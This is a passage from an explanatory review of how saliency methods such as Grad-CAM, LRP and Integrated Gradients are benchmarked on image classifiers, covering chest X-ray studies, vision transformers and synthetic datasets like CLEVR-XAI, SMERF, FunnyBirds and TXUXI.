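The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure. On the scenes, Grad-CAM had the best pointing game score of the six and the second-worst IoU. On the everyday objects, every method had an IoU of about 0.5, yet the brightest pixel fell on the object in only 22% to 33% of images. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this odd combination. In their results, Grad-CAM also has the lowest IoU of the six on both medical datasets, for ResNet-18 and for the second network they tested, VGG-19, although they write that it tends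 to do better than the other methods on these datasets. The results tables are therefore a better source for the scores than the discussion.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

A doctor's marking has more authority than a crowd worker's, because the doctor knows which part of the image should determine the diagnosis. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists' markings and used radiologists' performance as a human benchmark. According to Ridley's news report on the study, *Solving the 'black box'*, the team tested seven saliency methods on ten common pathologies, and all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. The team concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

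For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for pathologies that were small or had complex shapes. Part of this gap comes from the method itself, because its coarse grid cannot trace a thin or branching outline even when the network relies on one.

Grad-CAM also matched the markings better when the network was more confident in its answer, but the reason is unclear. The maps may be worse on difficult images. Or the network may be less confident because it is relying on something other than the pathology, in which case a map that misses the pathology accurately shows what the network used.

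Researchers still use these markings. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, compares a network designed to produce its own saliency maps with a standard network explained by Grad-CAM and two related methods. Both networks were trained on 223,414 chest X-rays with labels but no markings, and the markings were used only for testing. This comparison changes both the network and the saliency method.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

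Most of these results come from convolutional networks, but many current image classifiers are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others, so information can pass between opposite corners of the image in one layer.

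In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings of saliency methods on a convolutional network also hold for transformers. They ran 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, an extension of ImageNet with pixel-level outlines. Each map explained the class that the network predicted. They used absolute values throughout, so evidence against the class counted the same as evidence for it.

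They scored the maps in two ways. The box score comes from the pointing game, using the smallest upright rectangle around the object, and the mask score comes from the energy-based pointing game, using the object's exact outline. Random points got a box score of 0.61, and a random map would get a mask score of 0.18. The table lists the box score and then the mask score for the six methods that have both.

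| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | VarGrad | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (original transformer) | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.64 / 0.31 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.31 |
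| PVT-v2 (attention to a coarser grid) | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S (local blocks and a global grid) | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.56 / 0.29 |
| MobileViT (partly convolutional) | 1.00 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.88 / 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.74 / 0.44 |
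| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.92 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.39 |

The methods' rankings on one network were only weakly related to their rankings on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by box score on each network and compared the rankings for each pair of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Grad-CAM tied for first place on ResNet-50 and came last on EfficientViT-B2.

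Five other methods have box scores on all eight networks but no mask scores. Of these, LIME's box scores varied unusually little, from 0.80 to 0.94. The remaining two methods, Attention Rollout and AttnLRP, use the attention weights directly, and the team could apply them only to ViT-B/16. Their box scores there were 0.64 and 0.83, both below Grad-CAM's 0.93.

### Why the rankings changed

Grad-CAM works only if positions in the network's last grid of features still correspond to places in the image. EfficientViT has such a grid, but its linear attention, a form of self-attention that needs less computation, lets every position use information from the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much the strength of the features varied across the grid on 20 images. The variation was 0.29 of the average for EfficientViT, compared with 0.56 for Swin-B. With features this evenly spread,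 Grad-CAM still produces a sharp peak, but often in the wrong place.

Grad-CAM++ fails for a different reason. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so fluctuations tend to cancel. Grad-CAM++ instead gives every position $(i,j)$ in a feature grid $A^k$ its own weight, a ratio of higher derivatives of the class score $Y^c$:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

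ViT-B/16 calculates the class score from one extra token that draws on all the patches. The sum in the denominator then has many positive and negative terms, and can cancel the term that precedes it. When this happens, the denominator is close to zero and the weight becomes very large.

If this is right, Grad-CAM++ should be unstable only where attention connects the whole image. The team measured how much the maps changed when they altered the image slightly, so lower values mean more stable maps. On ViT-B/16, the average was 17.18 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-B, where attention stays within local windows, the values were almost identical, at 0.206 and 0.204. In a second run on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of them on MaxViT-S. That run used a different implementation, and Grad-CAM's value on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27, so the exact values are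 not very dependable. Grad-CAM++ was still less stable than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16.

For the plain gradient, Nishankar and colleagues suggest more tentatively that attention windows restrict how gradients pass between distant parts of the image.

### What the boxes hid

The boxes covered 59% of the picture on average and were usually near the centre. A method that produces one compact blob near the middle will almost always have its brightest pixel inside such a box. Grad-CAM produces maps like this because the last grid in several of these networks has only 7 by 7 cells, which software enlarges 32 times. A fixed blob in the middle of every image would probably score well too, although the study's random baseline does not test this. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run scored at least 0.92, which makes them hard to tell apart.

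On the three networks where Grad-CAM had a perfect box score, its mask scores were only 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, so 40% to 49% of the map's total value lay outside the object. No method had a mask score above 0.60 on any network. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent superiority was largely an artefact of using boxes, and note that VarGrad's mask score equals or beats Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks.

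That conclusion is a little too strong, because Grad-CAM is also best or tied for best by mask score on five of the eight networks, the same five as by box score. The masks do show that the best maps are far less precise than they seemed, and that VarGrad is a serious rival to Grad-CAM.

The box score also uses only the brightest pixel, while the mask score uses the whole map, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from replacing boxes with outlines. On Swin-B, the plain gradient was at chance by box score (0.62) but well above chance by mask score (0.29). Running the ordinary pointing game with the outlines would have separated the effect of the outlines from the effect of using the whole map.

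The study has other limits. It is a preprint that reports a single run, and its networks differ in size (from about 9 million to 88 million parameters) as well as design. With only eight networks, the significance test could detect only large differences. SmoothGrad had the best average rank on box scores, significantly ahead of the plain gradient and gradient times input. Nishankar and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM as a fast default for transformers without linear attention. It takes about 27 milliseconds per map, compared with 11 seconds for occlusion.

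### When the network is at fault

As with the outline in the horse case, any of these scores may be poor because the network used the wrong part of the image and the map correctly shows this. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that people cannot supply ground-truth explanations, because anyone who had the true explanation of a network's output would not need a saliency method.

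Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, conclude from experiments on chest X-rays that such benchmarks mainly evaluate the combination of network and saliency method, not the method itself. Their baseline scores differed from those of Saporta and colleagues, and they suggest that the two teams may have trained the networks and computed the maps differently.

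Saliency-Bench contains a likely example. Its pancreas scans without tumours came from one archive and those with tumours from another. A classifier could learn to recognise the source of a scan, perhaps from the scanner's settings, without using the tumour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mixing sources may have introduced such a bias. All six methods had very low IoU scores on this dataset, but the scores don't show whether the maps failed to highlight tumours that the networks used or the networks didn't use the tumours.

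The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' comparison of transformers with convolutional networks. On five of the eight datasets, attention maps from a ViT-B/16 had a higher IoU than maps from any of the six methods on a ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues credit the attention mechanism with giving more refined maps. But the maps also came from different networks, and a network that relies more on the object would score higher even if its maps were equally faithful.

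Rashid and colleagues defend IoU by arguing that, although a network may not use the region that people marked, this should not bias the comparison, since every method faces the same conditions. This argument fails when the network relies on a shortcut, because IoU then favours methods that highlight the marked region over methods that faithfully show the shortcut. The problem arises in their own experiment with portraits, where they scored maps for "brown hair" and "eyeglasses" against outlines of the hair and the glasses, but conceded that the network probably also used other features of the face.

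When several methods disagree about the same network, comparing them helps show whether a low score is due to the method or the network. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the object's box in 55% of images, compared with 88% for occlusion, which directly measures the effect of hiding each region. If the network had been relying on the background, occlusion should usually have shown that too, so Grad-CAM's lower score is probably due to a flaw in the method.

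### Scoring the network and the map together

One response is to treat the score as a measure of the network and the saliency method together. Baniecki and colleagues recommend their own framework for evaluating whole AI systems when the goal is agreement with human experts. A hospital choosing between two systems might reasonably want this, since maps that rarely fall on the pathology are a warning whether the network or the saliency method is responsible.

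A good joint score is less informative than a bad one, because an unfaithful saliency map can fail to show that the classifier relies on a shortcut. Joint scores also don't help developers decide which saliency method to trust, which is the purpose of a benchmark of methods.

*Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers construct ground truths in machine learning, recommends making several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results on each. Mohseni's team did this with attention maps and outlines, and Nishankar's with outlines and boxes. The comparison can show that a score depends on how someone drew the region. But if a classifier uses a shortcut that lies outside all the regions, a saliency map that reveals it will lose marks on every version, so the comparison won't expose the shortcut.

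### An ideal model that uses only the mask

Another response is to replace the network with a function that is certain to use the marked region. Rashid and colleagues did this in one of their experiments. If $G$ is the set of pixels inside the mask and $S$ is the set of pixels left visible, their ideal model outputs

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

which is the visible fraction of the object. Revealing a pixel inside the mask always raises the output by $1/|G|$, no matter what else is visible, and revealing a pixel outside it changes nothing. The correct map is therefore $1/|G|$ on the object and zero elsewhere. The two kinds of ground truth that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish are the same pixels here by construction.

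The experiment compared ways of approximating SHAP values on 574 images from ImageNet-S. Computing exact values for thousands of pixels would take far too long, so these methods start with large groups of pixels and repeatedly split the groups that matter most. The standard version splits the image into rectangles. ShapBPT, which Rashid and colleagues propose, builds its groups beforehand by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so the groups' borders tend to follow the edges of objects. This can save many evaluations, because their number grows roughly as $4^d$ with the depth $d$ of the splits. ShapBPT scored better than the standard version at each of the budgets tested, which were 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations.

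The ideal model answers the central objection, because a badly trained network can't explain these results. But the test is narrow. The model only adds up pixels, and the test mainly measures how quickly a method can find a region whose shape isn't given. This favors ShapBPT, because the region is always a whole object and its groups of pixels follow the edges of objects. The advantage might shrink for a model that used half of the object, or a faint shadow across it.

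The test also provides little evidence of how well a method works on a real network, whose response to one pixel depends on many others. The test can't evaluate Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM needs a network with layers and the ideal model has none.

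## Synthetic images with a built-in right answer

Researchers can also train an ordinary network on synthetic images designed so that only certain pixels carry information about the label. The program that draws each image records where it puts every object, so the researchers know which pixels those are and can check whether saliency maps highlight them.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, built a simple dataset by pasting filled or empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, with random colours, sizes, angles and positions. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, and the test images used backgrounds that the networks had not seen in training. The networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 17%, so they must have relied on the shapes.

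Even a highly accurate network may not use exactly the pixels in the mask. It may use only part of the mask, such as one corner of a triangle, or it may use pixels outside it. For example, an empty circle differs from a filled one in whether the background shows through the middle. Background pixels can also act as suppressors, which help the network separate a shape from the clutter around it. XAI-TRIS, another set of generated images, addresses this problem directly. Domeniconi and colleagues count any attribution to the background as an error, which is probably right for most of the picture but less certain close to the shape.

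Building in a right answer therefore requires evidence about the network as well as the image, and the main benchmark designs get that evidence in different ways.

### Questions about rendered objects

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) builds on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface. Each scene comes with questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and a network picks one of 28 answers. Different questions about the same scene concern different objects, so a saliency method can't score well by outlining every object.

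The team rendered 10,000 new scenes for their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, each with three to ten objects that often partly hide one another. They wrote a program to generate 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object whose pixels form the mask. Another 100,000 questions can involve counting, comparison or spatial relations, and have no single obvious mask. For a question about things the same size as the brown sphere, the strictest mask contains only the sphere, and more generous masks add the other objects that the program looks up to reach the answer.

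The network was a Relation Network, which extracts image features with four convolutional layers and then compares pairs of positions, taking the question into account. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues proposed two measures. Let $R_p$ be the map's value at pixel $p$, $G$ the set of pixels in the mask, and $T$ the $|G|$ pixels with the highest values in the map. Then

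$$\text{relevance mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}, \qquad \text{relevance rank accuracy} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on the object, the same formula used in the energy-based pointing game. Rank accuracy counts how many of the map's K brightest pixels lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object.

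Take a 4 by 4 image in which the object fills the four middle pixels, shown in bold:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 10 \\ 0 & \mathbf{4} & \mathbf{3} & 0 \\ 0 & \mathbf{2} & \mathbf{1} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The values on the object add up to 10 and the whole map to 20, so the mass accuracy is 0.5. The four brightest pixels have the values 10, 4, 3 and 2, and three of them are on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.75. The bright pixel off the object lowers the mass accuracy by 0.5 but the rank accuracy by only 0.25.

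Faint noise can lower the mass accuracy without affecting the rank accuracy. If every object pixel has the value 5 and each of the other twelve has the value 1, the rank accuracy is perfect, but the mass accuracy is 20/32 ≈ 0.63. With the same values and a 200-pixel object in a larger image of 128 by 128 pixels, the mass accuracy would be only 0.06.

Most methods give each pixel three values, one per colour channel, which have to be combined before scoring. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways to combine them, and squaring the values worked best for mass accuracy. Squaring suppresses faint noise. In the noisy 4 by 4 map, it would raise the mass accuracy from 0.63 to 100/112 ≈ 0.89. The rank accuracy would stay the same here because squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels.

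The table gives average scores for simple questions that the network answered correctly. Large objects are those with masks of more than 1,000 pixels. The last column uses a mask that covers every object in the scene.

| Method | Mass | Rank | Mass, large objects | Rank, large objects | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop (a form of LRP) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
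| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet (forerunner of Guided Backpropagation) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
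| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM came last in large part because it does worse on smaller objects. On large ones, its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the plain gradient. Its mass accuracy stays low, partly because Grad-CAM produces a single value per pixel, so it doesn't benefit from squaring.

These are also best-case scores, because the team tuned each method on the same questions used to score it. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black one. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower at the settings its inventors recommend. LRP is a family of rules, and the winning version passes back only positive contributions through the hidden layers. Another common rule, applied in every layer, did very poorly. Someone using LRP on a new network has no mask to tune against, so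 they can't assume a score like the one in the table.

Integrated Gradients puts 97% of its total value on objects but only 71% on the object the question is about. Whether the other 26% is a mistake depends on whether the network uses those other objects. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network may have to rule them out, and a faithful map would then highlight them too. Arras and colleagues tested their assumption on questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores barely changed (0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients). This is good evidence that the network relies on the target object, but it may also use the others, because answering a question about colour still requires finding the object.

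The results contradict two of the tests on photographs. Guided Backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passed, and Hooker and colleagues found Integrated Gradients no better than random. Arras and colleagues attribute the contradiction to those tests altering the network or the images. Their data suggest that Guided Backpropagation's failure was less complete than the randomisation test implied. About four-fifths of the value it puts on objects (0.58 of 0.72) falls on the right one, which a method that only traced edges could not achieve in scenes with up to ten objects.

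### Networks that follow a known rule

A network can answer CLEVR questions correctly in more than one way. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tried to control the way as well as the answer. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses 64 by 64 images with a black background and up to three white objects: the letter A or B, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. They trained networks on seven rules:

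| Type | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Simple | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Complex | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex | With the small box: 1 if the large box is there too, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Complex | The same, with the two boxes swapped |
| Complex | With the small box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without it: 1 if the large box is there, otherwise 0 |
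| Complex | The same, with the two boxes swapped |

There are twelve possible combinations of objects. After training, the team tested each network on new images of every combination for which its rule defines a label. Many of these combinations differ by a single object, so labeling them all correctly shows that the network responds to each object as the rule requires. Accuracy was 100% for the simple rules and at least 90% on every combination for the complex rules.

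Kim and colleagues also used mass accuracy, the share of a map's total value that falls on the relevant objects, and counted a score above 0.5 as a success. They tested ten methods, or 15 counting variants. For the simple rules, all passed on average except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation. Scores fell as more irrelevant objects appeared, even though the rule stayed the same. One version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's response with its response to a neutral reference image, was the only method to succeed on every combination for both simple rules.

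Every method did worse on the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. No method succeeded on all combinations, except one version of LRP on one rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under all the rules, so a user couldn't have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

Part of Grad-CAM's drop may simply come from a coarser grid. The network for the complex rules has four convolutional layers instead of three, and each one halves the grid's width and height. A cell of the last grid therefore covers about 16 by 16 pixels instead of 8 by 8, which is larger than either box. But Kim and colleagues found similar drops with two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16, so the grid doesn't explain the general trend. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations gave better gradient maps for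 the simple rules but showed the same drop on the complex ones.

The right map is also harder to define when the rule is complex. Suppose the network checks for the large box first, and the image contains the large box and an A but no small box. The rule gives 0 because the small box is missing, and the benchmark expects the map to highlight the large box. Yet removing the large box wouldn't change the output, because the result would then depend on the letter, and A also gives 0. Removing only the A wouldn't change the output either. The large box therefore matters under the rule, even though no single object matters when importance is measured by the effect of removing it.

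### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses the effect of removing a part as its ground truth. A program renders artificial birds from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. These parts allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

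Because the program can render the same bird without its beak, the team doesn't have to paint over anything. They also put birds with missing parts into the training set, and treated every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct. The network has therefore learned from such images, which avoids the main weakness of deletion tests on photographs. If $f(x)$ is the score for the bird's species and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same image without part $j$, the importance of that part is

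$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Suppose the score falls by 6 without the beak, 3 without the tail, 1 without the wings, 0.5 without the eyes and 0 without the feet. A saliency map's values add up to 10 on the beak, 8 on the wings, 5 on the tail, 2 on the eyes and 1 on the feet. The map puts the wings and tail in the wrong order and everything else in the right one, so the rank correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. Hesse and colleagues average this over $N$ images and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

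$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

This image alone would give a score of 0.95, and random maps would average about 0.5. Single deletion (SD) is the benchmark's measure of correctness. A second group of tests measures completeness, for example by checking whether the network still predicts the same species when only the highlighted parts remain. This group also penalises maps that highlight parts unnecessary for the prediction. A third test, contrastivity, checks whether maps for two different species highlight the parts belonging to each.

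The team tested 24 combinations of network and method. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods they could run on several kinds of network. LIME was about as complete but poor at showing how much each part mattered. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The ranking of methods varied by network, as it did on photographs.

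BagNet, a network designed to classify small patches separately and add up the results, got the highest overall score. An attribution map describes such a network almost exactly, so the score is partly due to the network's design. All the methods were weakest on correctness. They usually found the right areas, but their estimates of each area's relative importance were unreliable. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the methods are inaccurate or a list of separate importances is too simple to describe what the network does.

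As with the two copyright tags, the ground-truth importance of the beak and the tail may both be near zero if either is enough to identify the species. The completeness tests partly make up for this limitation by removing several parts together.

### Three backgrounds of increasing variety

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, varied the background instead of the rule. Their three datasets, called TXUXI, contain the same simple shapes. The first has a background of regular black and white lines, the second has one wood texture in every image, and the third uses 5,640 textures. A formula computes each label from features such as how often a pattern appears, and the formula's weights provide the ground truth. The team trained the same convolutional design separately on each dataset, with nearly perfect results.

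They treated the map and the ground truth as distributions that each sum to 1, and compared them using two metrics. MIN sums the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. For the noisy 4 by 4 map above, MIN is 0.63, the same as its mass accuracy. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much value would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so lower is better.

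The table gives EMD and then MIN for ten of the 13 methods.

| Method | Lines | Wood | 5,640 textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.035 / 0.060 | 0.032 / 0.068 | 0.019 / 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.053 / 0.099 | 0.032 / 0.094 | 0.022 / 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 / 0.077 | 0.045 / 0.073 | 0.030 / 0.144 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.075 / 0.048 | 0.036 / 0.095 | 0.032 / 0.143 |
| Plain gradient | 0.074 / 0.061 | 0.056 / 0.047 | 0.030 / 0.119 |
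| Grad-CAM | 0.225 / 0.084 | 0.313 / 0.029 | 0.256 / 0.038 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 / 0.027 | 0.322 / 0.020 | 0.249 / 0.025 |
| SHAP | 0.442 / 0.031 | 0.310 / 0.017 | 0.281 / 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 / 0.025 | 0.387 / 0.010 | 0.394 / 0.015 |
| RISE | 0.913 / 0.031 | 0.823 / 0.017 | 0.302 / 0.039 |

The top five methods by EMD all pass a signal back through the network to the pixels, and they score far better than the rest on every background. The MIN scores support this on the wood and the varied textures, but they place Grad-CAM second on the lines. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which the bright lines make worse and MIN penalises more heavily than EMD does.

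Even the best MIN score is under a quarter of the score for a perfect match. The study was meant to identify methods with low fidelity so that researchers could drop them. Dropping them seems hasty when every method was run at its default settings, because CLEVR-XAI showed how much a baseline or a noise level can change a result.

The scores for RISE are the most informative. Its EMD fell from 0.913 on the lines to 0.302 on the varied textures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that a network trained on thousands of backgrounds learns to ignore them, so hiding parts of an image affects its predictions less. If so, RISE's poor results on the first two datasets came from the training images as much as from the method.

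### The rankings side by side

Not every team tested every method. The last column gives a method's rank by EMD on the lines, the wood and the varied textures.

| Method | CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy | SMERF, simple rules | FunnyBirds | TXUXI, rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | Passes | Second-best overall, in a version for transformers | 2, 1, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | Passes | Best average across networks | 3, 4, 3 |
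| DeepLIFT | – | Passes | – | 5, 3, 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | Fails | – | 1, 1, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | Fails | – | 9, 8, 6 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | Fails | – | 4, 5, 4 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | Passes | Better on convolutional networks | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | Passes | Misses parts | 6, 7, 7 |
| LIME | – | – | Complete, but poor on relative importance | 11, 11, 12 |
| RISE | – | – | Misses parts | 13, 13, 9 |

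LRP and Integrated Gradients do well on all four benchmarks, the most consistent result in the table, although the versions and settings differ. Results conflict most clearly for Guided Backpropagation, which comes first on TXUXI but fails on SMERF, and Grad-CAM, which passes on SMERF but comes last on CLEVR-XAI.

SMERF's black background probably explains much of the first conflict. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and the basic forms of LRP all give black pixels a value of zero, so their maps put no value on the background. The four methods that fail lack this advantage, and any noise they produce on the black pixels lowers their scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score fell well below 0.5, even for the simple rules. CLEVR-XAI's grey background removes the advantage, and squaring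 the values in that benchmark also helped noisy methods such as Guided Backpropagation.

For Grad-CAM, the size of the target matters most. Its coarse grid suits the large, central objects in many photographs, but not a small sphere or a bird's foot. In 2022, Rao and colleagues evaluated all the methods at the same layers, because researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient methods at the input, which skews any comparison. Much of the apparent difference in performance between CAM and gradient methods may come from the choice of layer.

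Methods that hide parts of the image, called occlusion methods, can also score poorly on one benchmark for measuring what another treats as correct. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that these methods do badly because they show how a change to the input would affect the output, when an explanation should show what produced the output. But FunnyBirds defines importance as the effect of such a change.

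### Whether the network used the intended pixels

These benchmarks depend on knowing what the network used, and some have stronger evidence of this than others. TXUXI and the *Where's Waldo?* images rely on accuracy alone, which shows that the network got information from the shapes. SMERF tests the network on images that differ by one object, which shows which objects changed the answer, but not which pixels. For example, the letters A and B share most of their strokes, so a faithful map might mark only the places where they differ. FunnyBirds measures how each part affects the network itself, so its right answer stays valid even if the network learned something unexpected.

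Yang and Kim's BAM (2019) tests saliency methods by comparing maps from two networks. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2026), it pastes objects from one collection of photographs onto scenes from another and labels each picture by both object and scene. A faithful map should highlight different regions depending on whether the task is to classify the object or the scene. The comparison exposes methods whose maps depend mainly on the picture, but it doesn't measure how accurate any single map is.

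Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *XAI-Units* that many different models can fit the same data equally well, so knowing how the data arose isn't enough to know how a trained model works. For part of their benchmark, they therefore set the weights of small networks by hand. Each network shows one kind of behaviour, such as a feature that cancels the effect of another, so if a method fails, the fault isn't in the network. This also makes it possible to test software, and the team found a discrepancy in how a popular library implements a method. However, the hand-built networks work on tables of numbers. For images, *XAI-Units* provides shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and uses the foreground as the mask, so it's again uncertain whether a model relies on the area the mask marks.

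Rao and colleagues came close to guaranteeing a right answer for real photographs. They arranged several photographs in a grid and, in one version of the test, cut connections in the network so that the score for a class could depend on only one of them. Any value a saliency map then assigns to the other photographs must be wrong. The test can't show which pixels mattered within the connected photograph, so it catches only gross errors. Hesse and colleagues object that, in ordinary grid tests, the grid itself is unlike the training images.

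In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a framework that follows FunnyBirds and extends the removal of parts to black and white images, tables and time series. They report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. They also criticise earlier designs that compute labels from features such as area or the number of patterns, because these give a feature the same importance across the whole dataset, while a saliency map explains a single image. TXUXI developed from the same kind of design, so its ground truth is less reliable than its nearly perfect accuracy suggests.

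### From drawings to photographs

A method that works on white boxes may fail on a street scene, so Kim and colleagues treat SMERF scores as a rough upper limit on how well methods will do on real images. Their results support this view, since scores dropped when they used realistic baseball stadiums as backgrounds, even though the boxes and letters stayed the same.

Hesse and colleagues are more optimistic. When they gave their birds real backgrounds and textured parts, the results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They also note that several of their findings match earlier work on real data, but they still recommend using FunnyBirds together with tests on natural images. Tjoa and Guan generated images of cells, a subject closer to practice, with matching ground-truth maps, but a network trained on generated cells may still work differently from one trained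 on microscope images.

Differences between networks make these rankings of saliency methods as hard to generalize as differences between images do. The CLEVR-XAI network has 12 layers, and SMERF's main networks have a few. In Nishankar and colleagues' comparison, rankings carried over poorly from one network to another even though the photographs were the same. A ranking from a small network trained on synthetic images is unlikely to carry over any better to a large network trained on photographs.

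Synthetic images can still help indirectly, by testing the metrics that researchers use on photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues applied several of these metrics to ten saliency methods, on their own dataset and on FunnyBirds, and checked how closely each metric followed the known answers. Average Drop, a popular metric based on how much the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted regions remain, had the lowest correlation on both datasets. A map that highlights the entire image gets the best possible Average Drop score. ROAD did much better, and so did the team's own metric, ARCC, which combines ROAD with two others. These results favour ROAD over Average Drop for photographs, though the team could only confirm its advantage on generated images.

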